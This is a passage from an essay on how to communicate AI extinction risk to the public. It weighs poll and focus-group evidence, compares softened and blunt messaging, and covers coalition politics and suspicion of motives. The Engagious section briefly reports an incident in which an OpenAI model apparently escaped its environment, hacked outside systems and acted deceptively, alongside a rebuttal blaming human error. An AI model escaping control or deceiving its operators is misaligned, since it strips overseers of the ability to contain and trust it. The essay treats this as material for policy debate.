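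Superintelligence ranked low on this list too, but people could rate their concern about it highly without rating another item lower. Its average rating was above 2 ("somewhat concerned"), as was every other item's except AI suffering. The ratings of neighbouring items were often too close to tell apart, although the top three items were clearly ahead of the bottom twelve.

Half of the participants saw only a one-sentence definition of each concern. For superintelligence, the definition was that such an AI might shape civilization in ways "potentially" harmful to humanity, which is a softened description for anyone who expects everyone to die. The other half also read several paragraphs, which for superintelligence ended with the possible end of all life on Earth. The more frightening detail didn't put people off, but the longer descriptions raised ratings across the 16 concerns by only 0.14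 points, which could easily have been chance.

People who were worried about one item tended to be worried about the others (the average correlation was 0.48), so an advocate who talks about jobs may reach much the same people as one who talks about superintelligence. When Clearer Thinking asked about AI's effects in general, 55% of participants expressed high concern for society and 35% for their own lives. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people need a personal stake before they worry, though they might still need one before they act.

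The Seismic Foundation had already surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. People ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Asked about particular effects of AI, 60% were concerned about relationships and 57% about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues, who report these results, also say that around 60% of people in various polls, including Seismic's, were concerned about losing control of AI. So about as many people said they were worried about losing control as about losing jobs, and a difference appeared only when they had to choose.

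Relationships featured prominently in Seismic's survey but ranked near the bottom in Clearer Thinking's, which shows how much the results depend on wording. Seismic asked about disruption to relationships, which could include a child talking to a chatbot instead of their parents. Clearer Thinking asked about bonds with AI companions, which many people may see as a problem only for others.

Poll answers depend on the options offered as much as on the wording. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 29% of people named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named blackouts and 21% named lost jobs. Neither Trippenbach and colleagues nor Clearer Thinking offered electricity as an option. An advocate who wanted only to mention what people worry about most might talk about electricity bills, which have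 little to do with what a superintelligence might do.

Face-to-face interviews gave similar results. A canvasser questioned 101 people in New York and New Jersey, about half of them at their doors and the rest in parks and on the street. Of the 96 who had an opinion on superhuman AI, only two wanted companies to develop it under current rules or as fast as possible. The canvasser didn't ask people to rank harms, so the interviews don't show which harms would move them to act. They do show how easily people can misunderstand a question. Some people who said they hated AI then said they would be much less likely to support a politician who favoured "limits on developing more powerful AI", apparently because they had lost track of the word "limits".

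These surveys all show that many people worry about AI taking jobs, and that people rank superintelligence or extinction below more familiar harms. The familiar harm ranked first varies by survey. The surveys provide no evidence that most people are indifferent to losing control of AI.

### Age, sex and party

Young people seem more receptive to extinction warnings than older people. In 2023, YouGov found that adults under 30 were twice as likely as those aged 65 and over to be at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity. In the test of 18 messages, existential risk also did better among the youngest adults. Older people responded most to messages about jobs and children, even though many are retired and have grown children. Trippenbach and colleagues think these older people may be worried about their grandchildren.

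Women responded more than men to messages about children. In Clearer Thinking's survey, women were also slightly more concerned about AI overall, and about autonomous weapons and inequality in particular, but not noticeably more concerned about superintelligence.

Political differences in concern about AI have probably grown. In October 2025, Travis M. found no link between people's politics and their overall concern about AI, and wrote that the subject had not become political "yet". In September 2026, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. The two surveys asked different questions, which may explain some of the apparent change.

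YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that the share of liberals concerned about extinction from AI rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45% to 44%. Three years of extinction warnings may have helped to persuade liberals, and they don't seem to have made conservatives less worried.

Some milder subjects are more politically divisive. In Clearer Thinking's survey, conservatives were less concerned than progressives about AI causing inequality (r = −0.22) and discrimination (r = −0.16), but politics made no noticeable difference to concern about superintelligence. An advocate who talks about inequality instead of extinction could lose some of the conservatives they hoped to reassure.

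The Seismic Foundation also looked for the people most likely to act. It sorted respondents into 20 groups using 15 questions that asked them to place themselves between two opposing statements, then picked out groups that were both worried about AI and active in politics. One group, the Tech-Positive Urbanites, use AI enthusiastically, go to protests much more often than average, and are twice as likely as others to think AI could soon do almost everything in their jobs. A message about jobs should suit them. Another group, the World Guardians, vote and sign petitions but mostly think their own jobs are safe. They worry about future generations, climate change and AI making decisions in war. Seismic estimates that there are 31.2 million World Guardians across the five countries, compared with 20.2 million Tech-Positive Urbanites. Nobody has tested an extinction warning on the World Guardians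 separately, but they seem to care about dangers that don't affect them personally.

### Why a film about nuclear war moved people

In 1983 tens of millions of Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack. Trippenbach and colleagues include it among films that mobilised the public. That is hard to reconcile with their argument that people can't engage with extinction, because nuclear war is also an existential threat, and nobody in 1983 had lived through a full-scale one.

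They explain its success by the self-reference effect, people's tendency to remember information better when it relates to them. Children had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki at school. Many millions of people had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War, and people who remembered that war led the campaigns against nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s. Nobody has comparable memories of superintelligence, or of swarms of tiny machines taking people apart. This explanation fits their own finding that messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk. But they note that current worries about security had probably raised the scores for weapons.

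The explanation works less well for the people who watched the film. Most Americans alive in 1983 had been born after the war, and few of the older ones had lived in a bombed city. Most viewers had only pictures and other people's stories. If those were enough, people can care about a disaster without having experienced anything like it, and pictures and stories about AI might work too. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that films such as *The Terminator* have already given people a way to imagine an AI takeover, but that heroes and killer robots make it seem like fiction. That is a good objection to *The Terminator*, but *The Day After* showed ordinary people in and around Kansas City, and an advocate could likewise describe what would happen to the listener's own street.

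The film is also hard to reconcile with their claim that reminders of death make most people dismiss a message. It reminded viewers of death for two hours, yet they didn't dismiss it. Familiarity with the bombing of Hiroshima can't explain why, because it would have made those reminders more vivid.

If messages work better when the harm is familiar, their ranking should change as AI does. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that there was no strong evidence of growing public concern about existential risks, and YouGov's figures for liberals now provide some. Ortutay and Sanders describe AI evading human control as once science fiction and now a more pressing concern. People who have read about an AI agent escaping its operators' control can relate an extinction warning to that example, while respondents in October 2025 mostly had nothing similar. Testing the same 18 messages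 again would show whether this changes how people respond.

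## Starting with familiar harms and building up to extinction

If people respond more readily to harms they recognise, an advocate could start with those and bring up extinction later. A parent might join a campaign about chatbots and teenagers, come to trust the people running it, and hear from them a year later that AI could kill everyone. This is what John Sherman means by side roads. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay by a technology founder who is new to the field, defends the idea at greater length.

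The essay compares protest over extinction with protest over data centres. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town and stopped the project. Signing takes less effort than marching, so the comparison is a little unfair, but over 800 American community groups were organising against data centres. The essay also cites an experiment by Social Change Lab, a British research organisation, which measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about various AI harms. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index, lost jobs 58 and extinction 14. Over a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

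All of this supports opening with a familiar harm, but our advocate also needs the parent to back a measure that makes extinction less likely, such as a limit on building superintelligence. An age check on chatbots wouldn't count. The parent first has to keep listening when the subject changes to extinction. They then have to accept that a chatbot that harms a lonely teenager has something in common with a superintelligence that kills everyone, perhaps that companies build systems they can't reliably control.

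Campaigns lose people at every step, and the losses compound. If half the parents stay, 40% of those accept the connection, and half of those back a limit, only one parent in ten completes every step (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1).

### A script that went from jobs to catastrophe

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes closest to testing the whole sequence. The two-page report summarizes focus groups that the research firm held in two rounds that July and August. Conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women took part in dial tests, turning a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each passage. The second round's script had four stages.

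| Stage | What the script covered |
|---|---|
| Current problems | Jobs, data centers, harm to children, dehumanisation, privacy |
| Emerging problems | A real incident involving an OpenAI model |
| Future problems | People using AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others; AI threatening humans by itself |
| Policy | Government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports, a "kill switch", tighter controls on chip exports, state laws if Congress does nothing, more say for citizens over data centers |

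Engagious expected that talking about people's current worries would earn enough credibility to bring up catastrophic risks. The script for the first round then argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had warned of it. This approach didn't work on conservatives, who weren't convinced by the argument, though liberals found it fairly convincing.

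Before the second round, news came out that an OpenAI model had escaped its closed environment, hacked outside systems and behaved deceptively. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident, and reports that this had "a sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard about the incident, and many were horrified. Several mentioned films and television shows such as *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Star Trek*, but the future problems no longer seemed implausible to them.

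This helps anyone who wants to persuade conservatives that AI could be catastrophic, but it fits poorly with the theory behind the script. Conservatives in the first round had already heard about jobs and children and still didn't believe the catastrophic part, so whatever trust the script had earned on familiar harms wasn't enough. They seem to have needed evidence that an AI could get out of control, and a blunt advocate can offer the same evidence right after stating the risk.

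Even that conclusion is shaky, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which people received much better. Any of these changes might have helped, or the people in the second round might have been easier to persuade. Engagious describes no control group and no group that heard about catastrophe first, so we can't tell whether the order mattered. The summary also omits the number of participants and who paid for the research. Focus groups are usually small, and a sponsor who wants AI regulation might have preferred some findings to others.

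People also dispute what the incident showed. In Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times*, Anirudh Dinesh argues that it was a chain of poor human decisions and that no rogue AI escaped. The participants heard a version written to explain why the incident was worrying. Some might have become less worried after reading Dinesh, just as people in Katja Grace and Nathan Young's survey were less moved by arguments that came with counterarguments. An advocate could address this objection in advance by including the human mistakes in the story, since people will presumably also make mistakes with more dangerous systems.

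The participants supported all six policies in the first round, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. An advocate who wants only those policies may not need to mention extinction. But our advocate wants governments to ban superintelligence, and none of the six policies would do that. Engagious' outline of the script mentions AI threatening humans on its own but doesn't mention extinction, so participants may have supported the policies without hearing what the advocate believes.

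Some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. This finding came up almost by accident, but it is the closest to the advocate's aim. Conservatives in general were more willing to accept specific measures than "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently or that companies would obey them. If these reactions are typical, people may be more open to a strong measure than advocates assume, as long as someone explains how it would work.

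### Whether worry about one harm carries over to another

Worries about AI seem more likely to reinforce each other than to compete. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* makes the common-sense point that explaining a new danger of something doesn't usually make its other dangers seem less scary. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on distraction support this for people who read about extinction and are then asked about present harms. But the proposal depends on worry spreading from familiar harms to extinction, and a reader of the essay pointed out that we can't assume it does.

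The evidence is limited and mixed. Hoes and Gilardi used factor analysis, which groups answers that tend to rise and fall together, and found that existential risks and present harms formed separate groups. Worry about biased software would therefore predict worry about misinformation better than it would predict fear of extinction. But separate groups can still be related, and in Clearer Thinking's survey, people who worried about one AI harm tended to worry about the others. That could be because one worry leads to another, or because some people distrust technology in general. If general distrust is the reason, talking to a parent about chatbots won't make them more afraid of superintelligence.

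An organiser at PauseAI once expected that people who wanted to pause AI for any reason would eventually worry about extinction, reasoning that people who become vegan for the environment usually come to care about animals too. The organiser gave up the idea after thinking it over for about a year. Recruiting these people turned out to be harder than expected. The organisers of an 80,000-member Facebook group for artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright also got little attention.

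The plan failed before anyone could find out whether recruits would change their minds, so it shows little about the later steps. One ignored post in a Facebook group doesn't show much about the first step either. Artists who want to be paid for their work may not see why they should join a group that wants to pause AI. Still, the failure is a reason not to assume that a familiar harm will bring in a crowd just because it does well in a survey. The people fighting data centres had a planning decision to stop in their own town, and PauseAI couldn't offer the artists anything like that.

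The organiser now thinks PauseAI should put extinction at the front of everything it does, including protests about something else. When the group protested against Google DeepMind for breaking its safety commitments, the signs, the speeches and even a comic sketch mentioned extinction as a major reason to care. This approach uses a current event to get attention and tells people about extinction immediately rather than a year later.

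Some people who join a movement over familiar harms will never come to worry about extinction, however long they stay. One reader of *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* thought the risk of extinction was massively overblown but was seriously concerned about smaller harms. This reader would join a movement about harms that are plainly visible now, but not one that was only about extinction. The reader offered this in support of the essay, and it does support it if the aim is a bigger movement. But the reader has already heard the arguments about extinction and thinks they are wrong, and a year of campaigning together against biased software probably wouldn't change that.

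A volunteer who canvassed in spring 2026 for Alex Bores, a Democratic congressional candidate in New York, gives a more encouraging account. The volunteer had spent about 160 hours canvassing for various campaigns since 2020 and had never known an issue to hold voters' attention as well as AI did. About 90% of the voters in these conversations stayed to the end, even when the volunteer said, for example, that "we could lose control over it" and that AI companies don't know how their own systems work. The volunteer then described what Bores would do about these problems.

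This anecdote comes from a well-educated district, and the person telling it wanted the candidate to win and judged for themselves which conversations had been persuasive. One critic also thought the voters had misunderstood. Most people complain about what companies, governments and employers do with AI, so when they hear "loss of control" they may think of their boss. The critic compared this to UFO enthusiasts hearing that astronomers are concerned about "the UFO problem". The astronomers mean that so many people believe in UFOs, but the enthusiasts conclude that astronomers believe in alien spaceships.

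The volunteer replied that they weren't asking anyone to fear extinction more than unemployment. They said political allies only need to want the same thing, just as UFO enthusiasts and astronomers can both ask for better telescopes. That is a fair description of an election campaign, but it drops the second step, in which the listener comes to share the advocate's fear. The volunteer also thought that telling voters everyone will die soon would just discourage them.

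Other people have skipped the build-up without much trouble. The canvasser in *101 humans of New York on the risks of AI* explained in one sentence that some companies are trying to build AI far smarter than any human at nearly everything. Almost everyone questioned was worried that such an AI would become too powerful for humans to control. Even some people who were more excited than concerned about AI in general became worried when asked to imagine it. They seem to have been excited partly because they didn't think anyone could build one this capable. An advocate who discussed only present harms with them would never have learned that they needed to hear about superintelligence.

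Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at Anthropic, goes further. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, he describes telling strangers in bars, airports and Ubers that he is an AI researcher and thinks "we might all die". They usually swear and ask to hear more. His apparent charm may help, and he isn't asking them to join anything. But those who ask to hear more are at least willing to listen to the case about extinction, which is where starting with familiar harms is meant to lead.

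### Whether recruits would back the right measures

Even if the parent stays and accepts that AI could kill everyone, their campaign may still be asking for age checks on chatbots. Soares objects that sensible measures against deepfakes, or even against terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, are quite different from those that would stop superintelligence. He has watched friends and acquaintances in Washington promote concern about such terrorists for years, and as far as he can tell, it hasn't produced anything that would prevent the larger danger. He grants that the problems overlap a little and that pointing this out can win some support, but he thinks governments are extremely unlikely to stumble on an adequate response to a danger nobody has explained to them.

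A company could even satisfy the parent completely by stopping its chatbot from harming teenagers, and then go on to build a superintelligence. The reader who questioned whether worry spreads in both directions similarly argued that people who see a present harm as the real problem with AI are tempted to look for a fix that lets development continue. A halt to development would also give people more time to deal with job losses and biased software. The reader therefore thought that advocates should tell people who care about these harms that a halt would help with them too, and say openly that extinction is the more important reason for it.

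That advice could backfire when the message is about job loss. The volunteer who canvassed for Bores expects that a complete halt to AI development would now cause a recession. If so, people who joined a campaign to protect their jobs might leave when they realized that its main demand threatened those jobs. The campaign would then have recruited the people most likely to oppose its policy.

Anton Leicht also worries that the campaign itself would change. *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* argues that too few people fear AI catastrophe to sustain a popular movement, so organisers will have to draw on feelings about jobs, inequality, the environment and technology companies. Those causes are more politically attractive and could gradually take over the movement. Politicians could then respond to a general demand for AI regulation with laws that do little to prevent extinction, and most members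 would be satisfied.

Leicht also thinks that popular movements are bad at changing their demands, which AI policy often requires. A movement formed around pausing AI at the level of GPT-4, a model from 2023, would have had an unworkable demand by 2025, when Leicht was writing. Road safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to car design to speed limits because they could count deaths and show their supporters why, but there is no similar count to show whether the risk of extinction is falling. Leicht's other example is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different reasons around one policy. They couldn't easily be redirected to another cause, and the UK Independence Party, which had pushed for the referendum, did badly in the years after it. This is a reason to doubt that people who unite over data centres will later unite over superintelligence.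 It also suggests that a movement with one clear demand from the start, such as a ban on superintelligence, might hold together better than Leicht expects.

Leicht recommends narrow groups that each represent their own members, rather than a general movement. Examples are artists campaigning on copyright and the youth group Encode, which has worked on laws against sexual images of children. Such a group can help advocates when a bill suits them both and ignore them otherwise, and its members don't have to change their views.

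Defenders of the proposal reply that laws often grow beyond the harm that prompted them. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives the example of Molly Russell, a British girl whose father spoke out after her death about the harmful content that Instagram's algorithm had shown her. A coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. Parliament later passed the Online Safety Act, which went far beyond the original complaint. It required platforms to moderate content and check ages, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. The essay suggests that public support for child safety has kept the law in force, despite a repeal petition with over half a million signatures.

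The Act did spread, but only to other harms that online services do to people who use them or appear on them. Regulating the development of a superintelligence that the public has never used would be a much larger extension. The essay's better argument is that laws against present harms and laws against catastrophe use some of the same measures, including independent testing, incident reports and risk assessments before release. In 2025, California passed both a law on companion chatbots and the first American law aimed directly at developers of the most advanced models, who must now publish how they handle catastrophic risks. This shows that one legislature can deal with both subjects in a year, but not that the chatbot law helped the other one pass. The essay itself calls the bridge from familiar harms to the rules needed for the most advanced AI "unproven".

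How much this matters depends on what the advocate thinks would prevent extinction. Advocates who believe careful testing before release would be enough can sincerely work towards it with worried parents. For those who believe any superintelligence would kill everyone, testing rules would be only a partial step towards the ban they think is necessary.

Trippenbach and colleagues point out that campaigns on civil rights, the climate and gun rights all put their issues on the political agenda by making the public care more about them. But the people who joined the gun rights campaign, for example, wanted what it was campaigning for. These examples show that a mobilised public can get the law it asks for, which would be encouraging for parents who want safer chatbots, but they give less reason to think an advocate could turn those parents' support into a law about something else.

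Alex McCoy of Humans First thinks objections like Leicht's show a distaste for politics. McCoy told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape the result. If the AI safety community stays away, he said, "its concerns will be left out". He also thinks the community can never match the industry's money and influence by persuasion alone, so it needs allies with power of their own. He doesn't see present harms and extinction as separate subjects, because he thinks both come from executives and investors whom nobody holds to account.

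McCoy is probably right that a small group can't pass a strong law without allies, and the common cause he identifies would appeal to many people who will never fear extinction. But a law could hold executives to account without preventing superintelligence. An accountable, publicly owned laboratory could still build it, and if Soares is right, that would kill everyone.

Broad coalitions on AI already exist, and they have had to find wording that all their members can accept. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a declaration whose supporters include Steve Bannon, Bernie Sanders, labour unions and a conservative think tank. One of its priorities is "Keeping Humans In Charge". These supporters don't necessarily share the fear of extinction, and they may not agree on what the phrase requires. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* likewise finds little cohesion among Hollywood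 writers striking over AI, communities opposing data centers and researchers writing about superintelligence.

Sherman tells people who dislike the indirect approach that the direct one isn't working. "So like, how's it going? You're stuck," he told Transformer. He imagines a family in Ohio in which the father is uneasy about AI at work, a data center is going up behind the school, a teenager is using ChatGPT for unknown purposes, and an older child talks about leaving college for a job in construction. Sherman would talk to each of them about what already bothers them. He thinks the main task is to persuade people that they can make a difference, which fits the evidence that frightening messages work better when people believe the remedy will work.

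Sherman's side roads can also be short. He gives the example of saying that companies are building systems they don't understand or know how to control, and that experts say could kill everybody, then asking why we would let them. That takes about ten seconds and softens very little. Soares's complaint about time applies much more to a campaign that waits years before mentioning extinction. In 2025 he noted that the heads of AI companies expected AIs that outperform human researchers within one to four years. If they are right, a parent who joins a campaign today because of chatbots may first hear about superintelligence in 2030, which could be too late.

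### How many recruits would have to come round

A softened message can win over more people yet produce fewer supporters of the measures the advocate cares about.

| | Softened message | Blunt message |
|---|---|---|
| People won over | 200 | 60 |
| Share who go on to support limits on superintelligence | 10% | 50% |
| People who support limits | 20 | 30 |

The softened message wins over more than three times as many people, but the blunt one produces 50% more supporters of limits. To match it, the softened message would need 30 of its 200 recruits, or 15%, to support limits. In general, the break-even rate is the number of supporters of limits the blunt message produces divided by the number of people the softened message wins over.

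A campaign that loses people at several steps can reach 15% by improving just one step. If three-quarters of the parents in the example stayed instead of half, the overall rate would rise from 10% to 15%. But if the softened message won over only 100 people, 30% of them would need to come round.

The other 180 people also matter. If they write to their senators to support independent testing, and testing would reduce the risk, the softened message might be better even at 10%. But if they ask for a weak law and Congress passes it instead of a strong one, they could leave the advocate worse off. The calculation also treats all supporters as equal, although one who volunteers every weekend is worth many who sign a petition.

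No study has measured these rates. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding request on Manifund, Social Change Lab wrote that there was virtually no empirical research on how to mobilise people around AI governance. It planned to show people messages about different harms, then compare what they intended to do and whether they took an action such as signing a petition. That can help estimate how many people each message wins over at first, but not how many of those who sign because of job losses will support a limit on superintelligence a year later.

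A campaign group could test this approach fairly cheaply. It could send visitors to its website at random to a sign-up page about jobs or one about extinction, then send everyone who joined the same material about superintelligence. After six months, it would ask them all to sign a petition for limits. It should divide the signatures by the number of people who saw each page, because counting only those who joined would hide how many the extinction page put off. A third page could mention jobs and extinction together from the start, as Sherman and PauseAI's organiser both do in their own ways. If that page attracted nearly as many people as the one about jobs, the group would have little reason to delay mentioning extinction.

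## Suspicion of motives, political backlash and violence

People who hear an advocate say that AI might kill everyone may wonder what the advocate gains by saying so, as listeners often do when they can't check a claim. A claim is weak evidence if the speaker would profit from it whether or not it was true, and stronger evidence if the speaker stands to lose by it. In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams showed people an interview with a convicted criminal. He persuaded them when he argued for giving prosecutors more power, but hardly at all when he argued for giving prosecutors less.

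People have interpreted the same warnings from AI companies as either a confession or advertising. Senator Bernie Sanders took them as a confession, saying that the people building the technology "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity". Fortune (2026) reports that he promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

### The charge that extinction warnings are a sales pitch

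This charge became common in autumn 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation, and Alexander describes several versions of it. Some critics say the companies are boasting, since an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone must also be intelligent enough to run a business. Others say the companies want to distract people from plagiarism and water use, although experiments have found little sign that extinction warnings make people care less about present harms. The most popular version is about regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that suit it. If lawmakers decide that only a few large companies can handle such a dangerous product, those companies lose most of their competitors.

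The media scholar Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations, and that investors want to own the most powerful technology in history. A warning can therefore be "both alarmist and advertising" whatever the speaker intends, and Serazio doesn't accuse anyone of lying.

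Serazio has also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, which fit this argument less well. They show AI organising book clubs and writing children's fan letters. When AI companies advertise to the public, they apparently prefer to talk about efficiency. Investors may want to hear something different, but talk of catastrophe doesn't seem an obvious way to sell chatbots to people who still have to be persuaded to use one for their emails.

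The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks marketing is only part of the problem. In his view, AI companies have spent years presenting their staff as geniuses whose work nobody else can understand, and now believe this themselves. Journalists then assume that the people who make the technology must know best. Ball gives the example of a BBC *Newsnight* interview in which Geoffrey Hinton called a greater than 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not unreasonable" and the presenter could only answer, "Wow. Oh my god."

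Alexander calls all the stories about corporate plots "clearly false". He argues that experts without a company to promote are just as worried, and that some people gave up money to say so. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander also shows that some company leaders were worried long before they had companies. In October 2013, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, took part in a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about the danger of superintelligence. He didn't work in the technology industry then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed.

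This is strong evidence against a plot, because Amodei can't have been promoting a company he didn't found until 2021. It doesn't answer Serazio, though, since a sincere warning can still help sell shares, and it doesn't fully answer Ball, who accepts that people in the industry believe what they say. But Ball also mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who were warning about AI years ago and had no AI company to sell. Even if the industry had invented the story, it could still be true.

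How much suspicion a warning deserves depends on who gives it.

| Speaker | What they might gain from an extinction warning | What counts against that motive |
|---|---|---|
| Head of an AI company | Investors, customers, rules that keep out rivals | Some gave the same warning before they had a company |
| Employee who owns shares | A higher share price | Little, unless they also ask for something that would hurt the company |
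| Former employee | Fame, a new career | Some risked a lot of money by leaving or speaking |
| Academic with no company ties | Attention, research grants | They have no product to sell |
| Advocate at a nonprofit | Donations, book sales | They want laws that would cost AI companies money |

Suspicion can apply to reassurance as well. Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, who isn't worried about extinction, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

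Quoting the heads of AI companies, as ControlAI recommends, may lead people to accuse our advocate of advertising superintelligence, even though the advocate wants governments to ban it. Such quotations didn't convince the conservatives in Engagious's first round of focus groups, and some Americans in Politico's poll saw the leaders' warnings as marketing. It may help to start by quoting academics and people who have left the companies.

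### Suspicion of softened warnings

Listeners can also become suspicious when a speaker's stated reasons don't seem to explain the speaker's request. Nate Soares thinks this happened to SB 1047, the California bill that called for annual safety reports. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he quotes J.D. Vance, who complained that regulation would protect established tech companies from newcomers, and Senator Ted Cruz, who said it would put America behind China. Soares concludes that politicians saw an attempt at regulatory capture in an ordinary industry. He thinks people can often tell when someone with a drastic fear gives a mild message, and that the mismatch "smells fishy" to them.

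If Soares is right, softening can provoke the suspicion that advocates hope to avoid. A large company can easily pay someone to write a report every year, while a start-up may struggle to, so a law that requires only reports looks like something large companies might want. A ban on superintelligence, by contrast, would restrict the leading companies first.

The quotations don't show that softening caused the suspicion, however. Politicians who dislike regulation say similar things about many industries, and Vance and Cruz might have said the same about a bill that repeatedly mentioned extinction. Soares's friend who helped draft SB 1047 has been impressed by how well people in Washington received Soares's blunt book, but still isn't sure that the bill should have been blunter. Bluntness that worked in 2025 might not have worked two years earlier.

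In 1978 the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken had people read a politician's speech in favour of protecting the environment. Readers found it more persuasive when they believed the politician's audience was pro-business than when they believed it was environmentalist. People seem to discount a speaker who may be telling an audience what it wants to hear. An advocate who talks about jobs because the audience cares about them could run into the same problem.

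Neither this experiment nor the one with the criminal was about AI, and neither told participants that the speaker had been concealing a bigger concern. A closer test would give all participants the same article about chatbots and teenagers, then tell half of them that the author mainly fears extinction. Comparing the two groups would show how much trust the author loses when readers learn of that fear. A third group could read an article that mentioned both fears from the start.

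Some people already question the AI safety community's motives. Richard Ngo, a researcher formerly at OpenAI, said in a survey of experts quoted by Transformer that outsiders find it hard to know how far to trust the community's stated motives, because these tend to lead to the same outcomes as deliberately seeking power. Daniel Filan, another researcher in the survey, compared the situation to discovering that people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. The investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed efforts to tell the public about AI risk as "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money".

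Advocates can't do much about who founded Anthropic, but they can say who pays them, what they fear most and what law they want. If they campaign only on child safety and leave the rest out, a hostile journalist can report it, and parents who joined in good faith may have to explain that they aren't a front for something else.

### Whether AI risk is becoming a party issue

Some advocates soften their warnings because they fear a political backlash. Within days of Coxon's resignation, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. But by early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

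Trump's use of the word "hoax" looks like backlash, and it came when extinction was in the news. But he became more open to some limits over the following weeks, while the warnings continued. A president's remarks depend on many things besides how advocates phrase their warnings, so neither change is much evidence for or against softening. Trump's worry about China lasted longer than his talk of a hoax. Vance, who had recently read *AI 2027*, raised the same worry. When an interviewer asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause. His answer discouraged some of Soares's friends, but Soares was pleased that Vance was discussing the real problem. A milder description of the danger wouldn't have helped Vance with his question, but an explanation of how each country could check that the other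 had stopped might have.

Advocates could lose bipartisan support, as American environmentalists did. Richard Nixon created the Environmental Protection Agency, and George H.W. Bush signed a law against acid rain. Since then the parties have moved far apart on environmental policy, and environmentalism hasn't become more popular. The divide has made new laws harder to pass and caused policy to swing back and forth as presidents change.

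This split wasn't inevitable, since environmental protection still has support across parties in some other democracies. It came partly from the alliances environmental groups made and partly from opposition by fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks. Severe warnings may have contributed, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the parties also disagree about national parks and drilling.

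For AI, this suggests that advocates should worry about who their allies are at least as much as how they describe the risk. Sanders, who met Soares and Yudkowsky at MIRI's office in February 2026, is now one of the most prominent politicians warning about extinction. He wants to ban superintelligence, which makes him useful to advocates who want the same thing, but if voters come to think of extinction as his issue, some conservatives will reject it for that reason. Steve Bannon's support for keeping humans in charge of AI may help to prevent this. Talking about inequality instead of extinction probably wouldn't, since inequality divides conservatives and progressives more.

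Polls suggest that the parties have begun to diverge on AI risk, but not that conservatives have turned against the warnings. In YouGov's polls, concern about extinction has grown among liberals since 2023 but hardly changed among conservatives, whose concern should have fallen if there had been a backlash. Majorities of both parties also told AP-NORC in October that AI was developing too fast. However, a growing gap could give politicians a reason to take sides, and voters may then follow their own party's leaders.

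Some people whom advocates might expect to be put off by a blunt message haven't been. Soares asked seven national security professionals to endorse *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. Soares also reports that most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none of them would do so in public. These members may have believed the warning but expected a backlash against anyone who repeated it.

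### The attack on Sam Altman's house

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. It started a fire on top of the driveway gate, and nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas outside OpenAI's headquarters, where prosecutors say he tried to break in and threatened to burn down the building and kill the people inside.

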